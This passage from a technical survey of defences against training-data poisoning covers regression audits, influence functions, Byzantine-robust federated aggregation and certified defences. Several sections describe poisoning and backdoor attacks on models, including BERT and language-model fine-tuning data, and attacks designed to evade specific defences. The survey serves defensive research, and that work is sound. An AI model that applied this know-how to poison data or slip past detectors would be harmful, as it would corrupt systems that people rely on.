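Some such growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption in complexity theory, which implies that any exact algorithm needs time n raised to a power proportional to d. On regressions of Boston house prices against pairs of features, Moitra and Rohatgi bounded the minimum within a factor of two in most cases, and proved that some conclusions would still hold if half the data were removed. They obtained no useful bounds beyond three dimensions.

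Freund and Hopkins gave the same equations to a commercial optimization program, which repeatedly divides the range of possible coefficients and discards the parts it can rule out. It narrowed the gap to under 1% for 94% of the Boston regressions. They also found a fast, exact method for comparisons between a treated and an untreated group, and it resolved all seven microcredit studies that Broderick and colleagues had examined. With more features, the program often proved nothing. On 1,000 artificial observations with four features and a strong trend, it could not rule out that deleting a single observation would reverse the trend, while a method based on eigenvalues proved that a reversal would require deleting at least 10% of the data.

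*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gave the first useful bounds for regressions with hundreds of features. It starts from the exact effect of deleting a group of k examples, which is the group's summed gradient divided by the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, and splits this effect into the sum of the group's influences and a correction. Sorting the influences gives the largest possible sum exactly. To bound the correction, the paper limits how large the summed gradient of any k examples can be and how much curvature deleting them can remove.

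Each of these bounds limits the length of a sum of k vectors, which is the resilience condition from robust mean estimation when the vectors average zero. For each vector, the algorithm computes its inner product with every vector, including itself, and adds the k largest. It then adds the k largest of those totals. The result is at least the squared length of the longest sum of k vectors. For two deletions in the ten-example regression, the final bound is 1.60, which equals the true value.

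| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found to reverse the sign | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported growth | 3,895 | 110 (2.8%) | 29 (0.7%) |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Cash transfers, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 555 (5.4%) | 178 (1.7%) |
| Oregon Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 (0.6%) | 40 (0.2%) |

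The first regression has 209 features, most of them indicators of categories such as country, and the audit took 25 seconds on one processor core. The running time grows with the square of the number of observations, and memory limits the method to about 30,000 observations. The audit's bounds hold for any data set, but they are close to the truth only for well-behaved data with many more observations than features. For n observations and d features, the theory covers up to about n/√d or n²/d² deletions, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 1,000 deletions for 10,000 observations and 100 features, but only four for a spam filter with 5,000 features.

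### Deleting data is not the same as adding hostile data

All of these audits test how a finished analysis changes when data are removed. Suppose the company had audited its eight honest examples before the attack. All eight lie exactly on the line y = x, so deleting any seven leaves the slope at 1, and the audit would have shown perfect stability. Yet adding one hostile example at x = 4 and y = −4 would turn the slope negative, and a more extreme one could push it to any value. Broderick and colleagues make the same distinction. Least squares has unbounded influence, so it fails Hampel's test, but a particular least-squares result may easily survive the deletion of 1% of its data.

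The observations that drive a conclusion are not necessarily outliers. Moitra and Rohatgi point out that some outliers work against the conclusion, so removing them strengthens it. In one cash-transfer study that Broderick and colleagues examined, the researchers had already trimmed extreme values, but the results for the affected households were still fragile.

An audit is more useful against an attacker if the company runs it on the data it has received, including any hostile examples. If the attacker's only change was to add at most k examples, then deleting some group of at most k examples recovers the honest data. A proof that no deletion of at most k examples reverses the sign therefore also proves that the honest data alone would give the same sign. Rubinstein and Hopkins' bounds need no assumptions about the data, so an attacker can't produce a false favourable bound. But an attacker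 can easily make the bounds very loose by adding a few points far from the rest.

This argument fails under nasty noise, because the honest examples that the attacker replaced are no longer in the data. The proofs also cover only least squares, and Rubinstein and Hopkins list logistic regression and other convex losses as future work.

### Deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the only minimum of a strictly convex loss. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added a small damping constant to its diagonal. For a small image network with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This was a fairly easy test because it covered only the 100 most influential images, and they measured the actual changes by continuing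 training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

Larger tests were less encouraging. In 2021, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on regularization and on the test example.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been wrong to compare influence estimates with the results of retraining from scratch. In a deep network, the damped formula approximates what happens when training continues from the current model with the example removed and a penalty keeps the model close to where it was. That may be good enough for explaining a prediction or finding mislabelled data. It is less helpful for deciding whether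 to retrain without suspicious data, because a fresh training run may end at a different minimum.

Influence functions are harder to compute for language models because the models are so large. Newer approximations treat each layer separately and replace its part of the Hessian with a simpler matrix, and researchers have used one of them on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Even when the scores can be computed, they may not pick out the right text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, removed the documents with the most estimated influence on toxic output, and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts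 text.

### Influence as part of a defence

Part of the trouble was that high-scoring documents often contained ordinary text, such as punctuation and the word "the". IF-Guide fixes this by making influence part of the training objective:

1. Compute the average gradient for about 10,000 toxic pieces of text, and subtract the average gradient for harmless ones.
2. Use the difference to score every token in the training data, instead of whole documents.
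3. Start with the documents that have the most and highest-scoring tokens, and select up to 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of those with high scores.
4. Train the model to predict the other tokens as usual, but penalize it for giving the selected ones a high probability.

The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than normally trained models and up to three times less toxic than models treated with standard alignment methods. Using a small model to do the scoring for a larger one, together with batching and lower numerical precision, reduced the time for a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5.

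These results are impressive for text that nobody wrote to deceive the scoring. Coalson and colleagues' adversarial tests attack the finished model, which is a form of evasion. An attacker who knows about IF-Guide would instead write training text that gets low scores. IF-Guide also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to look for its cause, and the victim of a backdoor doesn't have them.

Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd addressed both problems in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). Once a model has learned a poisoned example, the example's loss and gradient are small, so plain influence estimation ranks it low. Sever missed some hostile spam for a similar reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts. They then look for test inputs on which a few training examples have unusually high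 influence, which suggests that those inputs are targets of an attack. In the best cases, the method found every hostile example without flagging a clean one, and it still worked against an attacker who partly knew the defence and optimized the poison to avoid it. It can trace an attack only after the target, or an input containing the trigger, has appeared.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses influence to test a model that may already be poisoned. The model writes summaries, and the attacker has corrupted between 2.5% and 50% of its fine-tuning data, for example by pairing positive documents with negative summaries. The defender measures each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and checks the most influential examples for signs of poisoning, such as toxicity or a mismatch in tone. The defender then adjusts the model to increase its loss on the examples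 that fail, a form of machine unlearning that takes a sixth to a quarter as much computation as retraining.

On average, the defence restored 85.3% of the model's original behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh also tested it against four attacks designed to evade it, including poison with only moderate influence and poison spread across many training batches. Recovery fell only to between 78% and 82%.

That is better evidence than most defences have, but it covers only four attacks and gives no bound for others. The defence assumes that effective poison must have unusually high influence. This is plausible when each poisoned example must have a large effect on the model, but much less so when many similar examples share the effect, because each then masks the influence of the others. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without clean documents could use the training examples with the lowest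 influence instead. An attacker who kept the poison's influence low would then be supplying the data that the defender trusts.

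## Federated training: limiting the share of hostile participants, from 2017

Influence estimates and data filters need access to the training examples, which the server in federated training never receives. Suppose 1,000 phones train a spam filter together without sharing anyone's mail. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each phone uses its own mail to compute an update (usually the gradient of the loss), and the server averages the updates and adjusts the model. Here the contamination rate η is the largest share of participants that the attacker may control. A hostile phone can send any list of numbers as its update. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 paper on generals who must coordinate despite traitors.

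Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server uses plain averaging, one hostile participant that knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector it chooses. The same is true of any weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights. The server therefore needs a different aggregation rule, and the obvious candidates come from robust statistics.

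### Ten updates, two of them hostile

Suppose, for example, that ten devices train a model with a single parameter. Eight honest devices send updates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Two hostile devices each send −9. The mean of all ten updates is (8 − 18)/10 = −1, so averaging them moves the model in the wrong direction.

The median is 0.95, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order, 0.9 and 1.0. Dropping the two lowest and two highest values and averaging the remaining six gives a trimmed mean of 0.92. Neither result changes if the hostile devices send −9 million instead of −9. But if the server trims only one value from each end, one −9 remains and the trimmed mean is −0.29.

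With many parameters, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, apply the median or trimmed mean to each coordinate separately. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. For n devices, of which at most f are hostile, it works as follows:

1. Measure the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. This is its score.
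3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore all the others.

In the example, Krum scores each update by its distances to its six nearest neighbours. The two updates at 1.0 score 0.19, the hostile ones score about 488, and Krum returns 1.0. Step 2 leaves out the farthest updates because otherwise one hostile device could shift the centre of all the updates and a second could submit an update at the new centre.

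| Rule | Result in the example | Hostile share it tolerates | Does the server need to know η? | Server time, n devices and d parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.00 | None | No | nd |
| Median | 0.95 | Below 1/2 | No | nd |
| Trimmed mean | 0.92 | Up to the share trimmed at each end | An upper bound | nd |
| Krum | 1.00 | 2f + 2 < n, or just under 1/2 | An upper bound | n²d |

The times leave out logarithmic factors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that raises the limit for Krum to f < n/2.

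### How large the remaining error is

If m devices each hold k examples from the same distribution, Yin and colleagues show that no rule can reduce the error below about

η/√k + 1/√(mk),

ignoring constants and the number of parameters. The trimmed mean matches this for strongly convex losses. The median adds a term of order 1/k, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. With 1,000 devices, 100 examples each and η = 0.05, the two unavoidable terms are 0.005 and 0.003, and the median's extra term is 0.01. With 10,000 examples each, all three are below 0.001. More data per device reduces even the attacker's contribution, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave less room for a plausible false one.

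Yin and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits. The hostile machines reversed their labels, so that a 1 became an 8, but did not try to exploit the rule in use. With two hostile machines out of 40, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With one hostile machine out of ten, a small neural network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under averaging, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean.

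Krum's original guarantee requires the noise in honest updates to be small relative to the true gradient. For 100 devices, ten of them hostile, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues limits that noise to about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good model, so the guarantee eventually stops applying unless devices average over ever larger batches.

Practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved that Multi-Krum is robust if each score counts one more neighbour. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, later bounded this version's robustness coefficient. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the squared error to the honest updates' average squared distance from their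 mean. With 20 hostile devices out of 100, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.33. Multi-Krum's is between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages 80 updates, and Krum's is between 1.6 and 7.8. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had given an upper bound of 8 for Krum.

These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better, although it consistently performs better in experiments. The coefficient is mainly a way to check a finished rule. It can also help choose a setting, since the upper bound is lowest when Multi-Krum averages n − f updates.

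### Honest devices that disagree

Each phone holds a different mix of mail, so honest devices can send different values. Suppose about half of them send −1 and the rest send 1. The right answer is close to 0, but with an odd number of devices Krum and the median return −1 or 1, even if no device is hostile.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi measured this effect on handwritten digits in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). In one test, 20 honest devices held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 devices were hostile and copied one honest device, so their updates looked the same as genuine ones.

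Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. In the −1 and 1 example, about half of all random pairs average to 0, so the median of the pairs is usually 0. The results with groups of two were:

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | 20% hostile | 20% hostile, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
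| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from the previous round's result, shortens any update that lies more than a set radius from it, and averages. This is one step of Huber's clipped estimator in many dimensions. Plain averaging did best against the copying attack, so a robust rule can do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop.

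Bucketing can raise the hostile share, because one hostile update corrupts its whole group. If 20% of updates are hostile, up to 40% of groups can be hostile with groups of two, and up to 60% with groups of three, which exceeds any rule's breakdown point.

No rule can remove the problem altogether, because the server cannot tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest user who, for example, receives mail in Icelandic. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. If η is the share of hostile devices and ζ² is the average squared distance between an honest device's gradient and the honest mean, no rule can guarantee a squared gradient below order ηζ² at the final model, however long training runs. The bound does not apply when one model can fit every honest device's data, because all their gradients then vanish at the same point. Such a fit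 is plausible for a very large network, but less so when users disagree about what counts as spam.

### Small shifts over many rounds

In the example with ten updates, the two hostile devices could send 0.7 instead of −9. Nothing would look wrong, because an honest device also sent 0.7, but the trimmed mean would still be 0.92. Near the end of training, when the honest updates should average 0, the same attack makes the trimmed mean −0.08 and pushes the model away from its best setting. The model settles where the honest average is 0.08, and further rounds do not correct the error.

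*A Little Is Enough* (2019) defeated the defences of the time with small changes of this kind, spread over many parameters, which could degrade the model or plant a backdoor. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, then proved that any rule that treats each round separately, as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean do, has this weakness. Against such a rule, the attacker can keep the loss above its minimum by an amount of order ησ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

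Their reply was to have each device send a running average of its own gradients, called momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old average.

With β = 0.9, this covers roughly the last ten rounds. Honest noise changes from round to round and mostly cancels, so its variance falls at least tenfold, and a consistent hostile shift, which does not cancel, becomes easier to see. If honest devices draw on the same distribution, then with any sufficiently robust rule the bound on the average squared gradient now shrinks to zero, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

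In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 devices, usually five of them hostile, momentum generally improved every rule. Momentum with centred clipping brought accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack close to that of training without attackers. But *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned the attack to get around centred clipping by using the reference point that the server broadcasts to all devices.

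### High-dimensional filters as aggregation rules

Coordinate-wise rules have the same weakness that stalled robust statistics in the 1980s. If the defender knows only that the honest variance is bounded in every direction, the error of these rules can be of order √(ηd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The covariance filter of 2016 avoids the factor of √d, but it requires the honest variance as an input and is too slow for models with millions of parameters. Two methods from 2025 address both problems, and both run the certificate as a test in every round of the algorithm.

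*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduced a filter called CAF that needs only an upper bound f on the number of hostile devices. CAF reweights the updates much as the earlier filter does, but continues until the total weight falls below n − 2f. It then returns the weighted mean from the pass with the smallest maximum variance. For 100 devices, five of them hostile, the error is provably at most about 0.6σ, where σ is the honest updates' standard deviation in their most variable direction. A fast version takes time of order fnd log d.

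*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts the possible gain over standard rules at a factor of √d, where d is the number of model parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that would be 1,000, but the gain is much smaller when there are few devices. Eighty honest updates can vary in at most 79 directions, so replacing their total variance with the largest variance in any one direction improves this type of bound by a factor of at most √79, or about 9.

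Allouah and colleagues tested CAF on image classifiers with 431,080 parameters, adding noise to protect users' privacy. Five of 15 devices were hostile in the tests on handwritten digits, and three of 13 in the tests on pictures of clothing. When hostile devices reversed their labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without an attack, while the medians and the trimmed mean reached little more than 50% at best. When hostile devices reversed the signs of their updates, CAF reached almost 80%. Multi-Krum matched CAF in one of the four main comparisons and did much worse in the others. All the devices in these runs used momentum.

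*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation further with a filter called RandEigen. The filter compresses each update by random projection to a number of coordinates proportional to log d, looks for outliers among the compressed updates, and stops when the largest variance stops changing. Its running time is of order nd, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 devices and about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, while two earlier filters took 32 to 42 seconds and averaging took less than 0.01 seconds.

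Those earlier filters were practical to run only because they split the parameters into blocks of 1,000, and an attack called HiDRA exploits both the split and their fixed thresholds. With 20% hostile devices, HiDRA reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10% for both filters, no better than guessing, while accuracy with RandEigen was 93.4%. For BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews was 92.7% with RandEigen and between 44% and 47% with the other filters. A backdoor in the same model worked every time without a defence and 6.6% of the time with RandEigen. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered BERT's accuracy by two percentage points.

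The proof is much weaker than these results. It covers only shares below one twelfth, and its error bound grows from 188σ at η = 0.05 to 903σ at η = 0.01, whereas a useful bound would shrink as the attacker weakens. HiDRA was also built to beat the older filters, so its failure is little evidence of how RandEigen would handle an attack designed for it. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that barely bias each step. Since RandEigen examines each round separately, the 2020 lower bound for small, consistent shifts applies to it unless the devices add momentum.

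### From corrupt updates to corrupt data

Critics of this research have argued that arbitrary updates are an unrealistic threat because an attacker would have to take over the training software. Feeding bad data to an intact device is easier but gives the attacker less control. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) summarizes the conclusion people drew from this, that attacks on updates are less dangerous than they look.

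Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this reassurance fails in personalized federated learning, where each participant gets their own model, which also draws on everyone else's. They assume the system reliably learns from a participant who supplies enough honest data. Such a system will also learn whatever model a hostile participant's data describes, so data alone can reproduce the effect of any attack on the updates. Conversely, an attack on the updates can reproduce the effect of any bad data, because a device can always compute its update from that data.

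Checking that phones run the official software is therefore not enough. Because of the equivalence, the impossibility results for devices with very different data also apply to data poisoning. However, the equivalence is about what an attacker can eventually achieve, and an attack through data may take many more examples or rounds than one through updates.

### Realistic shares, and what fake accounts do to them

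Experiments in which 20% of devices are hostile may be a poor guide to the risk for a service with millions of users. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, including Google researchers, argued that earlier work had misjudged the danger to deployed systems. It tested attacks on overall accuracy under what the group considered realistic conditions, and found that simple defences left even its own new attacks largely ineffective. *BadSampler* (2024) agrees that earlier studies assumed too few devices, too many hostile ones and attackers who knew too much, but it presents a new attack intended to work within realistic limits. Neither paper settles how dangerous backdoors are to deployed systems.

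The cap must also hold in every round. If 5% of all devices are hostile and the server picks ten at random each time, three or more of the ten will be hostile about once in 87 rounds. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end has no guarantee in those rounds.

The argument that large hostile shares are unrealistic depends on how the attacker gets them. Breaking into phones is expensive, but many services let anyone open an account. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares fake accounts, priced at $1 each, with compromised devices, priced at $100 each, on a system with about 3,400 honest devices. The server defended itself by shortening overlong updates. At a hostile share of 5%, 170 compromised devices cost $17,000 and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while 179 fake accounts cost $179 and lowered it by 1.4 points. Fake accounts lowered accuracy by 7.5 points at a 20% share, which cost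 $850, and by 17 points at a 30% share, which cost $1,458.

At those prices, controlling 1% of a service with a million honest users would cost about $1 million with compromised phones and $10,000 with fake accounts. The cap on η is then a limit on the attacker's budget, and a rule that tolerates just under half the participants being hostile offers no protection once fake accounts outnumber real ones. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Momentum also needs registration, because it tracks each device from round to round. If the attacker can act through different participants each time, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that keep a history.

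## Training methods that carry a certificate, from 2019

Robust aggregation limits how far hostile devices can shift a shared model in one round, but a user may want a guarantee about a single prediction, such as the classification of one email. From 2019, researchers designed training methods to provide such guarantees. A typical certificate proves that an attacker who changes up to a given number of training examples cannot change a given prediction. By contrast, the 2017 bound for outlier filters covered only the average loss, and computing it required clean data.

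### Fifty models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data so that each example can influence only one of many models. The method (DPA) has three steps:

1. Assign each example to one of k parts with a hash, a fixed calculation on the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
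2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or deleting one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

(a − b − t)/2

insertions or deletions, rounded down, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

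Suppose 50,000 images are divided among 50 models, and 31 of the models label a new picture "cat", 12 "dog" and seven something else. Nine hostile examples can change the vote to 22 against 21, which leaves the label as "cat", but a tenth can reverse it. The prediction is therefore certified against nine hostile examples, or 0.018% of the training data. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. Against nasty noise, the same prediction is therefore certified for only four replacements, or 0.008%.

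The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the company assigned its messages to parts in rotation as they arrived, one inserted message would move all the later ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seed.

The proof needs no assumptions about how clean data is distributed, and it works for neural networks. It also applies when the company's data is already contaminated. If that data contains up to nine hostile insertions, the clean data alone would have produced the same verdict, so the company can compute the certificate from the data it has. Each message affects only one model, however long it is, so attackers lose the advantage that very long messages gave them against SpamBayes.

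*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. It also describes bagging, a related method that trains models on random, overlapping samples and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability.

In Levine and Feizi's results below, the median certificate is the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images are both classified correctly and certified. Training times are totals for one graphics processor, though the parts can train in parallel.

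| Data and type of attack | Models | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Share of training data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs, insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% | 2.2 hours |
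| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% | 5.5 hours |

The certificate for k models can never exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many models, which leaves each with little training data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on 200 images and classifies only 35% of test images correctly. Their votes are so divided that the certificate is smaller than with 50 models. A defender can compare certificates to help choose k, and after training can use the certificate to check each prediction.

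The last row uses a version for attackers who can change only labels. Because these attackers cannot alter the images, all the models can share features learned from the whole collection without its labels, and each model needs only about 50 labels to turn those features into a classifier. The training time excludes learning the features, which happens once. For telling ones from sevens, a specialized form of this method certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. This is close to half, the limit beyond which no method can work.

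### Refining the vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates from the same kind of ensemble by splitting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece to train several models. A poisoned example can then affect a fixed group of models, but the ensemble is proportionally larger. Some models in that group may not have been voting for the leading class anyway, so corrupting them does less to change the prediction.

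*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels. If all seven models that voted for neither "cat" nor "dog" prefer "cat", then "cat" wins the run-off 38 to 12, and reversing the result takes at least 13 changed votes instead of 10. The certificate must also account for attacks that push "cat" out in the first round or get a different runner-up into the second.

Both refinements still assume that one hostile example can completely control the model it reaches. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attacks on labels. It calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand and includes those numbers in the certificate for the vote. If an attacker must change the votes of ten models and each can withstand two flips, reversing the original vote takes 30 flips instead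 of ten. The calculation is exact and runs in polynomial time, but only for sufficiently wide neural networks. When the individual models were robust, splitting the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than using very many small ones. The experiments suggest that splitting the data sometimes hides robustness that a single model would have.

### Noise and privacy

Another way to limit the influence of individual examples is to add noise to training. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues added noise to the labels in 2020, using a method called randomized smoothing. Levine and Feizi describe it as equivalent to flipping each training label with a fixed probability q, training a classifier, and taking the consensus over all possible flips.

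A simple version of the certificate, for two classes, compares likelihoods. Suppose an attacker flips r labels before the random noise comes in. Any particular set of noisy labels then becomes at most ((1 − q)/q)^r times as likely as before. If noisy training on the clean labels misclassifies a message with probability p, the attacker can raise this probability to at most

p × ((1 − q)/q)^r,

and the consensus is safe as long as the result is below one half. With q = 0.4 and p = 0.001, each hostile flip multiplies the bound by 1.5, so the certificate is 15 flips. Sharper calculations give more.

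Training on every possible set of noisy labels is impossible, but for linear classifiers Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the consensus of the resulting classifiers directly. The noise greatly reduces accuracy. Levine and Feizi report that on all ten digits, clean accuracy was below 60% and most images had no certificate against even 200 label flips. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips. Adding noise to the training images instead of the labels has produced smaller guarantees. The largest certificate reported for ones and sevens covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 images.

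Differential privacy offers a more general guarantee of the same kind. Its purpose is to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. *Abstract Gradient Training* gives the standard definition. For any two data sets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(training on A gives an outcome in S) ≤ e^c × P(training on B gives an outcome in S) + δ,

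where c is the privacy loss (usually written ε) and δ is a small allowance for failure. A model that changes little when any one person's data changes also changes little when that person is an attacker. Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu pointed out in 2019 that private learners resist poisoning for this reason, and that the protection weakens as the attacker poisons more examples.

The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of replaced examples, r. Applying the definition once for each replacement turns the factor e^c into e^(rc), and the allowance δ grows in a similar way. Suppose private training on clean mail has a 1% chance of producing a model that blocks a certain contract offer, and c = 0.1. Ignoring δ, ten hostile messages can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, and 30 can raise it to at most about 20%. Beyond 46 messages, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer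 informative. With 100 hostile messages, the factor is about 22,000. Holding the chance to about 2.7% would then require c = 0.01, and a smaller c means more noise and lower accuracy.

The privacy guarantee covers replacements directly, so it applies to nasty noise without the factor of two that partition voting loses. But it concerns the probability over repeated training runs, so a company that trains once and deploys the result could be unlucky.

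### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how large certificates can be. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

The formal conjecture concerns one input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts that input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. Then for every learner there is an attack that reduces its accuracy on that input to chance or below while changing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can insert and delete examples.

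In the earlier example, one shop's newsletters make up just under 1% of the mail, so a learner needs about 100 messages to see one. An attacker who can change 100 of 10,000 messages can relabel all of the shop's newsletters. Here n is about 100 and N is 10,000, so N/n is also about 100.

Wang and colleagues generalize this with two theorems about pairs of possible truths. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two truths assign to any event. Telling them apart takes at least about 1/D clean examples. An attacker can make one look identical to the other by changing DN examples on average. When 1/D clean examples are also enough, n is about 1/D, and the attacker changes about N/n examples.

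They work through three kinds of task:

- With k classes and perfect features, the learner only has to match each cluster of inputs to a label. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/k defeats any defence.
- With m unrelated inputs that the learner can only memorize, the two figures are m and 1/m.
- With bell-shaped classes, the bounds also depend on how much closer the input is to its own class centre than to the next.

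The limit can be too pessimistic when honest labels are noisy. Suppose honest users label a newsletter "spam" 55% of the time. A learner needs about 100 labels to have an 84% chance of finding the majority view. With 10,000 labels, the attacker must flip about 500 to reverse the majority, which is 5 times N/n. If the honest majority is 50.5%, the learner needs about 10,000 labels, and with a million labels the attacker must flip about 5,000, which is 50 times N/n. This ratio keeps growing as the majority gets closer to 50%, so multiplying the limit by a fixed constant cannot correct it. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for tasks with reliable labels.

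Where it holds, partition voting is as good as any defence up to a constant factor. The defender can split N examples into N/n parts, each with the n examples needed for most models to vote correctly, and the certificate is proportional to N/n. The way to get larger certificates is to find learners that need less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the ensemble could hold twice as many. The certified attack sizes roughly doubled at similar accuracy, and on traffic signs they more than tripled. The improved models trained for three to five times as many passes over the data. The same reasoning explained why a nearest-neighbour defence had seemed more robust than DPA at low accuracy. When DPA's models used the same image features as that defence,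 DPA's certificates were similar.

The conjectured limit applies to how much poisoned data the best possible defence can tolerate. Ordinary training can fail with much less, and some attacks on language models need only a small number of poisoned documents, which stays constant as the training set grows.

### Following ordinary training step by step

Most companies train one model, not 50. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify such a model by tracking every value that its parameters could have reached under attack. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for each parameter:

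1. Start each interval at the parameter's known initial value.
2. For each batch of training data, bound every example's gradient over all the models inside the current intervals.
3. Using these bounds, find the largest and smallest average gradient that the attacker could cause by changing up to m examples in the batch.
4. Move the lower end of each interval by a training step with the largest gradient, and the upper end by a step with the smallest.
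5. After the last batch, bound the harm that the worst model inside the intervals could do.

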